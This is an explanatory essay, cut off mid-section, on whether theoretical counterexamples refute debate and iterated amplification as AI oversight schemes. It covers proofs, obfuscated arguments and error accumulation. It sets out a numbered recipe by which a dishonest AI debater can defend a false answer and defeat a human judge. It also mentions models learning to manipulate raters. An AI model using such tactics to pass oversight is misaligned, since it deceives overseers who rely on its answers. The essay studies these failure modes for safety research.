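# Do Theoretical Counterexamples Refute Debate and Amplification as Ways of Overseeing AI?

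## Debate, amplification and the claims made for them

Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and iterated amplification in 2018 as ways to supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Both are oversight schemes, meaning procedures by which a weaker supervisor rewards or accepts the answers of a more capable AI system. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge decides who wins. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI model, and combines the answers. The person then trains the model on the result and repeats the process.

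Debate and amplification each have a problem that might defeat them. In debate, a dishonest debater might win with an obfuscated argument, a large argument for a false conclusion whose few flaws neither debater can locate. Such arguments came up in early experiments with human debaters, and theorists have since studied them. Amplification might suffer from error accumulation, in which small mistakes in subanswers grow into a wrong final answer. It is unclear how much harm either problem would do in practice. Whether a theoretical flaw refutes an oversight scheme when nobody has measured its harm depends a good deal on what the scheme's supporters had claimed for it.

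### Why supervisors need help

Much of the training of current AI models depends on people demonstrating good answers or rating the model's own, which works as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify a contract of several thousand pages, and would produce only one training label by doing so. If a second AI system points to a few suspect lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether those lines contain a flaw.

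In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) warned against training instead on something easier to measure. User satisfaction, for instance, may track long-term benefit reasonably well until a model optimises hard for it. The model may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Debate might reduce a human supervisor's job to checking a single fact. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The AI that submitted the change traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which calls a software library. The only remaining disagreement is about which version of the library the live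 system runs, and a human can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

### One holiday question under both schemes

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduces its scheme with the question of where to go on holiday. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the question and each state an answer. Nobody assigns them sides, and they may agree. In this example, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali.

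They then take turns making short statements. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when they reach a limit on the number of statements, or when one debater resigns because nothing they could add would change the judge's mind. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater towards whatever wins. A debater who changes their answer partway through loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because he had already given a better answer than Alaska.

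The judge never sees the complete case for Bali, which would cover beaches, prices, weather and every objection and reply. These possible arguments form a branching tree, and a debate follows one path through it. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only if each debater attacks the other's weakest points. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between human players while at OpenAI, told Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser raised the relevant criticisms. Debate is meant to supply a training signal over many questions. After training, users can take the model's opening answer and skip the argument.

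All of this assumes that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. Eight years later, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) still listed it among the scheme's doubtful premises, along with the assumption that the two debaters are equally able.

Barnes also used the holiday question to illustrate amplification. The person starts with decomposition, which means splitting a question or argument into subquestions or subclaims that together settle it. Here the subquestions include which climates the person likes, what flights cost and whether their passport will be ready. A copy of the model answers each one, and the person reads the answers and chooses Bali. The original question and the final answer become a training example, from which the model learns to give in one step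 the answer that the person and the copies reached together.

At first the model answers at random, and the person does all the useful work. In the next round the copies of the model are slightly better, so the person can give them harder subquestions and reach better answers, which the model then learns. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines subanswers. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of that person.

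Amplification needs a person with several copies of the model to do better than one copy alone, though the improvement can be small. Christiano and colleagues thought that ten copies performing 10% better than one would still give a useful signal. In this version of the scheme, an independent copy answers each subquestion and there is no opponent, whereas in debate the answers come from a debater trained to win.

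### What the 2018 theorem covers

Irving and colleagues supported debate with a result from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They proved that, under optimal play, debate with a polynomial-time judge can solve any problem in PSPACE.

A polynomial-time judge takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Doubling the length might multiply the steps by four or eight. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with the same kind of limit on its memory, however long the computation takes. It includes perfect play in many board games, provided the games have a limited length.

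The proof builds up from short debates. Let $H$ be the judge and $q$ the question. With one statement $x$ from Alice, she wins if some $x$ makes the judge accept. If Bob may reply with $y$, Alice needs an $x$ that survives every reply:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement such that, for every reply" to the formula. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas can express exactly the problems in PSPACE.

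For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below $2^{100}$, a range with too many numbers for the judge to check. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is also false, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, Bob picks again, and after about 100 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can test. If Alice lied about the total, she must either lie about that number or have contradicted herself earlier.

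But Bob has to know in every round which half contains the false count, and Alice has to know the true counts to defend them. The theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, added that their model also assumes a judge who makes no errors, and offered the complexity results as analogies. They drew a similar analogy for amplification, which splits questions repeatedly and so matches another standard definition of PSPACE, as recursion to a polynomial depth.

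### Completeness and soundness

Debate theory takes its standards of success from interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. Completeness means that an honest debater with a correct answer can win, and soundness means that a dishonest debater cannot benefit from a wrong answer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, quantify completeness and soundness. Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. A protocol has completeness $c$ if, whenever the true answer is yes, an honest Alice gets a yes verdict with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does. It has soundness $s$ if, whenever the true answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability of a yes verdict to at most $s$, whatever Alice does. They require $c$ to be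 above one half and $s$ to be below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between $c$ and $s$.

A scheme that lacks completeness is less useful because people throw away good answers, while a lack of soundness leads them to reward bad ones. The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives up some completeness to protect soundness. It rejects even a correct argument if the argument lacks stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of subclaims can overturn the main claim.

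The second debater also has a mathematical purpose. A single prover can convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, but the theorem that shows this requires an exact mathematical description of the computation. Human judgement has no such description and can only be queried as a black box, and the theorem fails in general for computations that query a black box. With two competing provers, the result holds again. Chen and colleagues have since found single-prover methods for some special cases, such as computations whose output stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong.

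Basic amplification has no honest and dishonest players, so the definitions do not apply to it directly. The closest equivalent is a requirement that the combined answer be right when most of the subanswers are right. Amplification could fail this requirement if errors in the subanswers accumulate.

### Four claims that a flaw might hit

Supporters of these schemes have made or hoped for claims of very different strength.

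According to the idealised theorem, honest play wins when debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem would be false if some problem in PSPACE had no polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gave the right answer. The 2018 proof rules this out, and it holds even if real debaters have limited computing power or real judges are gullible.

A bounded guarantee is the claim that honest play wins when both sides have similar, limited computing power. A dishonest strategy that defeats every honest opponent of comparable power, on a question that meets the guarantee's stated conditions, would make it false. The conditions differ between protocols. The 2023 protocol lets an honest debater win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, but the debaters must write out an entire argument that humans could in principle check. The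 2025 protocol removes that requirement but adds a stability requirement. A mathematical error can also undermine a claim of this type. An early preprint of the 2025 work had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and repaired.

Neither kind of proof establishes the practical claim that using or training with the scheme improves answers on real questions. That claim would be false if, in fair comparisons on such questions, people or models did no better with the scheme than with a method that takes fewer resources. The evidence from 2018 was slight. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a machine judge that saw only six pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when debaters chose the pixels and the liar had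 to commit to a false digit in advance. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. They said this gave no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. Shah and colleagues reviewed later debate experiments and described the results as mixed.

The strongest claim, the safety claim, is that people can rely on the scheme for systems more capable than their supervisors. It would be false if the scheme rewarded wrong answers often enough, or at bad enough moments, to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to defend for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Training must have brought both debaters close to the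 best possible play, and at that point the system must err in no more than a small fraction of cases. The error rate must stay low after deployment, and errors at that rate must not add up to an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument along these lines. Their version of the claim tolerates some wrong answers, so a high rate of bad cases would refute it but a single one would not.

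### Counterexamples and breaks

From here on, a counterexample means a described case, supported by an argument, in which a scheme would reward or return a wrong answer. The case may or may not have occurred. A break is a counterexample or result that defeats a stated claim made for a scheme. A counterexample can break one claim without breaking the others.

In a hypothetical travel agency, two AI debaters who know far more about travel than the customers argue over which holiday each customer should take, and the customer judges. Customers choosing alone pick the trip that suits them best in 900 cases out of 1,000, and with debate they do so in 997. In the other three, the best trip involves a ferry, and the debater arguing for a worse trip wins because the customer is certain that all ferries are dangerous and no evidence changes their mind.

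This counterexample refutes a strict safety claim, that customers can rely on every answer. It does not refute the practical claim, since debate still produced 97 more good choices. It also does not refute the idealised theorem, which assumes a judge who makes no errors, or a bounded guarantee of the kind that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, which uses human judgement as the standard of correctness. A looser safety claim, that at most one customer in a hundred ends up on the wrong trip, also holds, but this could only be established by counting the failures.

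Now suppose the problem lies with the debaters. Alice makes a false claim about the cheapest route, and Bob could refute it only by searching more combinations of fares than either of them can. The idealised theorem still holds, because Bob would find the cheaper route if his search were unlimited. But the example refutes any guarantee that honest play wins on every question between equally limited debaters, even if no customer has ever asked about such a route. Whether the agency should stop using debate depends on how often such questions come up and whether Alice would learn to exploit them.

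## How an obfuscated argument defeats an honest debater on paper

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how to construct an obfuscated argument. They had noticed such arguments in debates between people about physics problems, but the simplest version can be written with just a few letters and the word "if".

The counterexample applies to a recursive form of debate. Alice states an answer and splits it into subclaims that together imply it. Bob picks the subclaim he believes is false, Alice splits that one, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. Bob wins if this last claim is false; otherwise Alice wins.

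### One false claim among a thousand

Suppose Alice has to defend a claim $F$ that both debaters know to be false. She picks another proposition $A$ that, as far as either of them can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. She then makes two claims:

- (1) $A$
- (2) $A \Rightarrow F$, meaning "if $A$, then $F$"

In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If $A$ is true, then claim (2) is false. If $A$ is false, claim (1) is false and claim (2) counts as true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and to pick it Bob has to guess whether $A$ is true.

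Alice can split each claim again. To defend (1) she picks a proposition $B$, and to defend (2) a proposition $C$, each with a 50% chance of being true:

- (1.1) $B \Rightarrow A$
- (1.2) $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$
- (2.1) $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$
- (2.2) $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$

These four claims are the leaves of the argument, where the splitting stops. Suppose $A$ is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because each has a true conclusion. The other pair contains exactly one false claim, because $A \Rightarrow F$ is false. If $C$ is true, (2.1) is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion, while (2.2) is true because its premise is false. If $C$ is false, (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false. When $A$ is false, the same reasoning applies to the first pair, with $B$ in place of $C$.

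| $A$ | Other proposition | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| true | $C$ true | (2.1) |
| true | $C$ false | (2.2) |
| false | $B$ true | (1.1) |
| false | $B$ false | (1.2) |

If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent of each other, each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one.

The same step works at any depth. Take any claim $X$ and a new proposition $Y$, and replace $X$ with the pair $Y \Rightarrow X$ and $(Y \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$. If $X$ is true, both members of the pair are true. If $X$ is false, exactly one of them is false. Every round of splitting doubles the number of claims and leaves the number of false ones at one, so an argument of depth $d$ has $2^d$ leaves, of which one is false. The chance that $k$ random checks find it is

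$$\frac{k}{2^d}$$

At depth 10 there are 1,024 leaves, and 20 random checks find the flaw about 2% of the time. At depth 20 there are 1,048,576 leaves, and even 1,000 checks find it only about 0.1% of the time.

The debate follows one path, so at depth 20 Alice makes only 20 splits and does not have to write out a million claims. Bob has to guess right at all 20. If he guesses wrong once, he is attacking a true claim, every claim below it is also true, and he loses.

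Even if Bob knows enough to pick the faulty branch with 90% probability at each split, he reaches the flaw in only about 35% of debates of depth 10 and 12% of debates of depth 20.

The construction leaves open where Alice would find enough suitable propositions. The propositions must be too hard for either debater to settle, but the judge must be able to check the leaves built from them.

### The factors of RSA-2048

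Factoring large numbers is a concrete example. RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes and has 2,048 binary digits. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors, and RSA encryption relies on that difficulty.

Barnes and Christiano imagined a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. Alice falsely says it has none. She picks a number $X$ that the debaters think is about as likely to have a factor below it as above it. She then claims that there is no factor below $X$ and none above $X$. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could repeat the choice on smaller and smaller ranges and factor the number.

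In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob won because he knew the true count for each half. Here he knows that a factor exists but does not know where it is. Alice might also cut the range into a thousand intervals at once. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that at most two of them would then contain a factor, and Bob would have to check every interval to be sure of finding one.

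For his own argument, Bob runs a test that reports that RSA-2048 is not prime, and he offers a proof that the test is reliable. The proof's two steps are that a certain lemma is true and that, if it is true, the test always identifies such numbers correctly. Alice can reply as Bob did to her, that she cannot say which step is wrong but is sure that one of them is. If the judge checks, the steps of Bob's proof are always correct, and Alice's claims about her intervals are almost always correct too.

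Barnes and Christiano did not believe this example would actually defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. Bob might convince the judge that checking his proof is much easier than factoring. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be evidence that it has none, whereas failing to find a factor would be evidence of very little. Judges could learn to reject any argument that depends on a search like the one for a factor.

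In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing one of the repaired protocols, Barnes attributed the difference to what the debaters understand. They can use mathematical concepts to judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they know nothing that would let them identify which interval contains a factor.

### A recipe for ordinary language

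Barnes and Christiano were more worried about arguments that give the judge no such clue. They gave a general method for building them:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer even if it were false and people merely assumed it, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
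4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat the procedure on whatever your opponent disputes.

Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that a tax cut raised employment in some region. She claims that firms with larger tax savings hired more people than other firms, and that this shows the tax cut worked. The factual claim may be false, or those firms may have hired more people for another reason, in which case the inference is flawed. Bob may be sure that the tax cut had no effect without knowing which step is wrong. Whichever he attacks, Alice has another subclaim ready, perhaps about how the firms recorded part-time staff.

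After enough rounds, Alice either is defending something true or has accumulated false claims that the rules of the debate let her assume. With enough relevant false assumptions, she can easily defend almost any answer.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

An obfuscated argument defeats an honest debater only if all of these premises hold:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
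2. The argument has many steps and few flaws, and neither debater can find a flaw.
3. The honest debater cannot show the judge that this argument differs from a large honest one.

If neither debater knows the right answer, a wrong verdict only reflects their ignorance. Barnes and Christiano wanted a scheme that would bring out anything a model knows, so the failure for them was that debate could reward an answer both debaters knew was wrong.

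This premise is often easy to satisfy. Experts regularly recognise a wrong answer from experience, without working through a particular argument for it. The premise would also hold if the debaters could inspect each other's internal states, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. They said this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob would know that Alice was lying but would still have to find the false step.

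It is more doubtful that Bob would be unable to find the flaw. Alice has to spread the possibility of error evenly over many steps, so that nothing Bob knows makes one branch look worse than another. Factoring happens to allow this, but a commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* thought that it might often be hard for other questions, and that researchers might be able to identify when it is possible. For instance, a lie about what a foreign text means might soon lead to a contradiction.

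A reply to that comment argued that weaker forms of obfuscation are common. When asked for the best option of some kind, Alice may give the best she has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. But in most such cases Bob can win if he gets more computing time, and the judge can see whether the verdict changes when one side has more resources. Factoring is different because a long search usually yields nothing until it succeeds. It remains unclear whether situations like factoring arise without some further structure that an honest debater could exploit.

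In her 2025 comments, Barnes also thought it plausible that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

The argument also has to be fragile, so that even a few errors can make its conclusion false. If Alice could reach a false conclusion only when 10% of her 1,024 leaves were false, twenty random checks would find a false leaf about 88% of the time, compared with 2% when only one leaf is false.

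The premise concerns debaters of similar ability. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may know where the flaw is and steer him away from it. When asked about this, Irving accepted that debate cannot be expected to work in such cases. Obfuscated arguments are a separate problem because they could defeat Bob even when he knows everything that Alice knows.

Bob cannot convince the judge that there is a mistake somewhere in Alice's large false argument, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a large true one. At depth 10, the judge would have to tell an argument with one false leaf in 1,024 from an argument with none, and checking half the leaves would give only an even chance of finding the error.

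Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how the debater actually reached the conclusion, but this is often true of honest arguments too, since the debater may have relied on intuitions that they cannot pass on to a layperson and must construct a longer argument instead. Honest arguments can also be as long as obfuscated ones, and as easily brought down by one error. Barnes and Christiano drew up two partial honest arguments about physics problems, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

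Bob could also ask for a debate about whether Alice's argument is suspicious. A reader of *Debate update* suggested this and was told in a reply that it was the obvious next step, but that Bob's reasons might be hard to defend in a debate. After solving many physics problems, he may simply feel that Alice's approach makes things messier than they need to be. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) had raised a similar concern, that a debate about whether someone is arguing fairly may be harder to judge than the original question.

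This premise fails for RSA-2048, where Bob can explain what is wrong with Alice's approach. How often it holds elsewhere depends on how well experts can explain their sense that something is wrong, and no theorem settles that.

### What limited debaters can verify

Debate was meant to check arguments far too long for anyone to write down. The 2018 theorem covers PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent about what an earlier statement meant. For debaters with unlimited computing power, this extended the result to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. They hoped that a model with limited computing power could still use its own concepts to find its way through a huge argument, and would have to unpack only a few parts for the judge.

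Obfuscated arguments persuaded them that this hope was too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what that debater can verify with it. In complexity theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can be trusted only on problems in the class MA.

MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes a single proof of reasonable length. Arthur has limited time to check it but can make random choices, such as which parts to examine. A problem is in MA if Merlin can convince Arthur of every true answer with high probability and of any false answer with only low probability. The proof may be very hard to find, but it must be short enough to write out and check. For limited debaters, the entire argument, in terms the judge can follow, must therefore be short enough for them to produce.

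In a simplified version of a case from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 simpler steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out the 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands it into 1,000 more. This takes 2,000 steps, 99.8% fewer than the full explanation. But if one of the first 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob can be sure of finding it only by having Alice expand them all, which takes the full million steps.

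If the debaters can write out a million steps, they do not need a recursive debate. Barnes and Christiano noted that both could write their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws. A reader proposed a similar scheme in which each debater writes a complete argument at the start and the other quotes passages from it. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate might run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

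Even with this limit, debate can check arguments that are too large for an unaided person, provided they are small compared with the computing power used in training or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could make them wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. Experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more answers than they could prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable amount of time. This gap might be even wider for a model that has learned from vast amounts of data.

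### Which claims the counterexample breaks

The idealised theorem still holds, since a debater with unlimited computing power would pick the false branch every time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) still treats the PSPACE result as valid for unbounded debaters. But the theorem does not cover debaters with limited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it tempting to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that oversight research should focus on learning instead.

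The RSA example shows that, if factoring is as hard as it seems, the original recursive protocol cannot guarantee that an honest debater will always beat a dishonest one of similar computing power. Researchers had hoped for this guarantee but had not proved it. More generally, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the dishonest debater has an efficient strategy that forces the honest one to solve an intractable problem in order to win. A sensible judge would distrust Alice's argument about factors, but this does not help the honest debater because the judge in the recursive protocol rules only on the last claim. The example can therefore break the guarantee even though Barnes and Christiano do not think it poses much of a threat to debate in practice.

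*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still calls obfuscated arguments a "major obstacle" that earlier work faced in designing provably correct protocols. The guarantees for later protocols hold because they include conditions that rule out this problem.

To refute the practical claim, that debate improves answers on real questions, a critic would also have to show that:

- obfuscated arguments are available for a substantial share of those questions;
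- debaters would learn to use them during training;
- judges would fail to discount them;
- the honest debater would often have no shorter or more robust argument for the right answer;
- the resulting mistakes would cancel out whatever debate gains on other questions, compared with a cheaper method.

The safety claim is more demanding, so it might take less to defeat it. But a critic would still need the first four premises to hold for systems more capable than their supervisors. The critic would also have to show that the failures were too frequent for the stated tolerance or affected decisions where even a few are unacceptable, and give a reason to think that developers could not recognise these cases and handle them another way. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions lack a small or robust argument, which supports part of the critic's case, but they offered this as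 a judgement and did not measure how common such decisions are.

### Why Barnes calls it a completeness problem

Barnes wrote in 2025 that she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem, although Alice winning with a false answer looks like a failure of soundness. A judge can prevent Alice from winning this way by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but that would also mean rejecting many honest arguments.

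Suppose 100 debates each end with one debater presenting a large argument and the other insisting that it has a flaw somewhere. The argument is honest in 80 of them and obfuscated in 20, and the judge cannot tell which is which. Accepting every argument rewards 20 wrong answers, while rejecting every argument rewards no wrong answers but loses 80 right ones. If the judge accepts half at random, the judge will on average reward 10 wrong answers and lose 40 right ones. Any rule that treats the two kinds of argument alike can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

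Rejecting suspect arguments also lets dishonest debaters defeat a large honest argument by saying they are sure it contains a mistake but cannot find it. A judge who always accepted this objection would dismiss Bob's proof about RSA-2048 along with Alice's claims about its factors, and would learn nothing about whether the number is prime.

An honest debater can lose simply because their argument is long. Kovařík and Carey studied a simplified debate in which each statement reveals one true feature of the world. If the question is whether all of 50 features are present, and they are, the honest debater has to reveal all 50, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. An honest debater with only 49 turns runs out of turns before finishing, even though both debaters know everything about the world and so aren't limited by computing power.

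How much a cautious judge would lose depends on whether honest debaters can usually find better arguments. Barnes hoped that, for most things a model knows, there might be a compact argument that a single error would not defeat. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

But she also thought exceptions were easy to find, and cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A model might learn to translate a language by reading enormous amounts of text without ever seeing a translation. Its evidence for choosing one meaning over another could be spread over millions of sentences, none of which is convincing alone. Even if the model were right, a judge who accepted only short or robust arguments would have to reject its answer.

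## Error accumulation in amplification, on paper and in tests

Amplification has no dishonest debater, so nobody is trying to hide a flaw. If the final answer is wrong, either some subanswers were wrong or the person split the question badly. Barnes and Christiano still thought the weakness they had found in debate "might be an important quantitative limitation" for amplification too.

Error accumulation can refer to three different problems:

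- Random errors are occasional slips, which different copies of the model make on different questions.
- Shared errors are mistakes that every copy makes on the same question, for instance because they all learned the same falsehood in training.
- Unanswerable subquestions are questions that a decomposition depends on but that no copy knows how to answer.

Running more copies can fix random errors, but it does little about shared errors or unanswerable subquestions.

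### How small errors compound

If a task has $n$ steps, each step goes right with probability $p$ independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result, then the task succeeds with probability $p^n$. A model that is 99% accurate on each step succeeds at a 100-step task about 37% of the time and at a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

Amplification can also compound errors from one round of training to the next. Suppose a model gives bad answers 1% of the time, and a person combines ten of its answers so that one bad answer spoils the result. About 10% of the combined answers are bad. If the next model learns to imitate these and the person combines ten of its answers, about 63% of the results are bad. After a third round, nearly all the results are bad, because each now rests on $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ answers of the original quality.

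These figures rest on two pessimistic assumptions. The first is that the new model copies bad answers as often as it sees them. Some versions of amplification instead have the person and the copies score the model's answers. If the scoring fails 1% of the time, an answer's average score shifts by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a terrible answer would still usually score far below a good one.

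The other assumption is that every step must be right for the conclusion to be right. The traveller choosing between Bali and Alaska can be slightly wrong about the price of flights and still pick the right place. If a conclusion holds as long as no more than 50 of 1,000 subanswers are wrong, a 1% error rate will practically never overturn it, because only ten subanswers will be wrong on average.

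### What voting removes

The obvious remedy is to ask several copies the same subquestion and take the majority answer. With three copies and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong:

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3$$

For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ this comes to about 0.03%, and a task of 1,000 steps now succeeds about 74% of the time. Five copies reduce the error to about 0.001% per step.

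The calculation depends on the copies making mistakes independently. Suppose instead that on each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every copy gives the same wrong answer. Even if voting removed every other error, the 1,000-step task would succeed only 37% of the time, however many copies voted.

| Method | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, 1% random error | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
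| Majority of three, 1% random error | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| Majority of five, 1% random error | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| Any number of copies, 0.1% shared error | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

Voting can even increase the error rate. If a question is misleading enough that each copy gets it wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65% of the time, and adding more copies pushes the rate towards 100%.

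### Christiano's reliability amplification

Christiano worked on this problem in 2016, when he proposed reliability amplification, a procedure for making a model that usually behaves well do so more often. He planned to alternate it with ordinary amplification, which makes the model more capable but less reliable.

Three copies of the model discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. If all three copies are sound, the result is sound too. If two are bad, the procedure will probably fail, but if each copy has a 1% chance of being bad, two are bad only about 0.03% of the time.

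Most of the risk comes from cases with one bad copy, which arise about 3% of the time. Picking a proposal at random would choose the bad one in a third of these cases. That gives a failure rate of about 1%, which is no better than using a single copy. The procedure therefore helps only if sound copies can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they reject the bad one nine times out of ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

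Majority voting removes errors faster than amplification adds them only if the model is reliable enough at the start. In the earlier example, any one bad answer out of ten spoils the result. If an ideal majority vote of three follows each round, a 1% error rate rises to 9.6% and then falls to 2.6%, which leaves the model less reliable than it began. A 0.1% error rate rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%. The break-even point is an error rate of about 0.35%. Christiano argued more generally that if voting roughly squares a small error rate while amplification only multiplies it by a constant, a sufficiently reliable model can become both more capable and more reliable.

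The argument holds only if the copies fail independently. Three identical copies that always answer a question the same way will fail together. Christiano's version assumes that each copy has a small chance of being bad and that a sound copy behaves well on every input, so it does not cover questions on which every copy fails. He treated those as a separate problem called security amplification.

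The copies must also be able to agree. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies choose at random and can't recognise each other's good answers. Voting then can't single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Long plans are harder still, because three sound copies may have three different plans. Once the group follows one copy's first step, the other two can take over only if they understand the rest of that plan. A bad copy much more capable than the others could also sway the discussion. Christiano thought that if reliability amplification did not work well, cascading failures might make it impossible to build a powerful aligned system out of weak ones.

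### Subquestions that no copy can answer

When a reader asked how obfuscated arguments would affect amplification, Barnes replied that the equivalent is a decomposition that includes questions the model does not know how to answer. She added that without unpacking the whole tree of questions, people cannot always tell whether it is a tree of this kind, which gives a wrong answer, or a good one, which gives a right answer.

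For example, suppose a company wants to know whether a program has a security hole. The person splits the question into 1,000 subquestions, one for each function in the program. One function contains a hole too subtle for any copy to find. Every copy says its function is safe, and 999 of the 1,000 subanswers are correct, but the person wrongly concludes that the program is safe. Voting would not help, because "safe" is the best guess about each function and every copy will make it. The copies would give the same 1,000 answers about a program with no holes.

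So amplification can fail even when most of the subanswers are right. The example also shows how splitting a question can make an answer worse. The model may have learned that programs written in this style almost always have a hole somewhere, in which case a single copy asked about the whole program would have said it was probably unsafe.

The person could ask for probabilities instead. If each copy estimates a 0.5% chance of a hole in its function, and the functions are independent, the program has a 99% chance of at least one hole. If each estimate is 0.005%, that chance is only 5%. Probabilities would therefore help here if the copies could reliably distinguish a risk of one in 200 from one of one in 20,000, which would be hard with code they have already failed to assess.

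A person can choose a bad decomposition by accident, because they may not know which subquestions the copies can handle. A model trained to split questions as the person does will learn the same habits. How often this would happen is unclear. Copies that know they are stuck can say so, and the person can then try another split, so the dangerous cases are those where each subquestion looks easy.

### A million moves without a mistake

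In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

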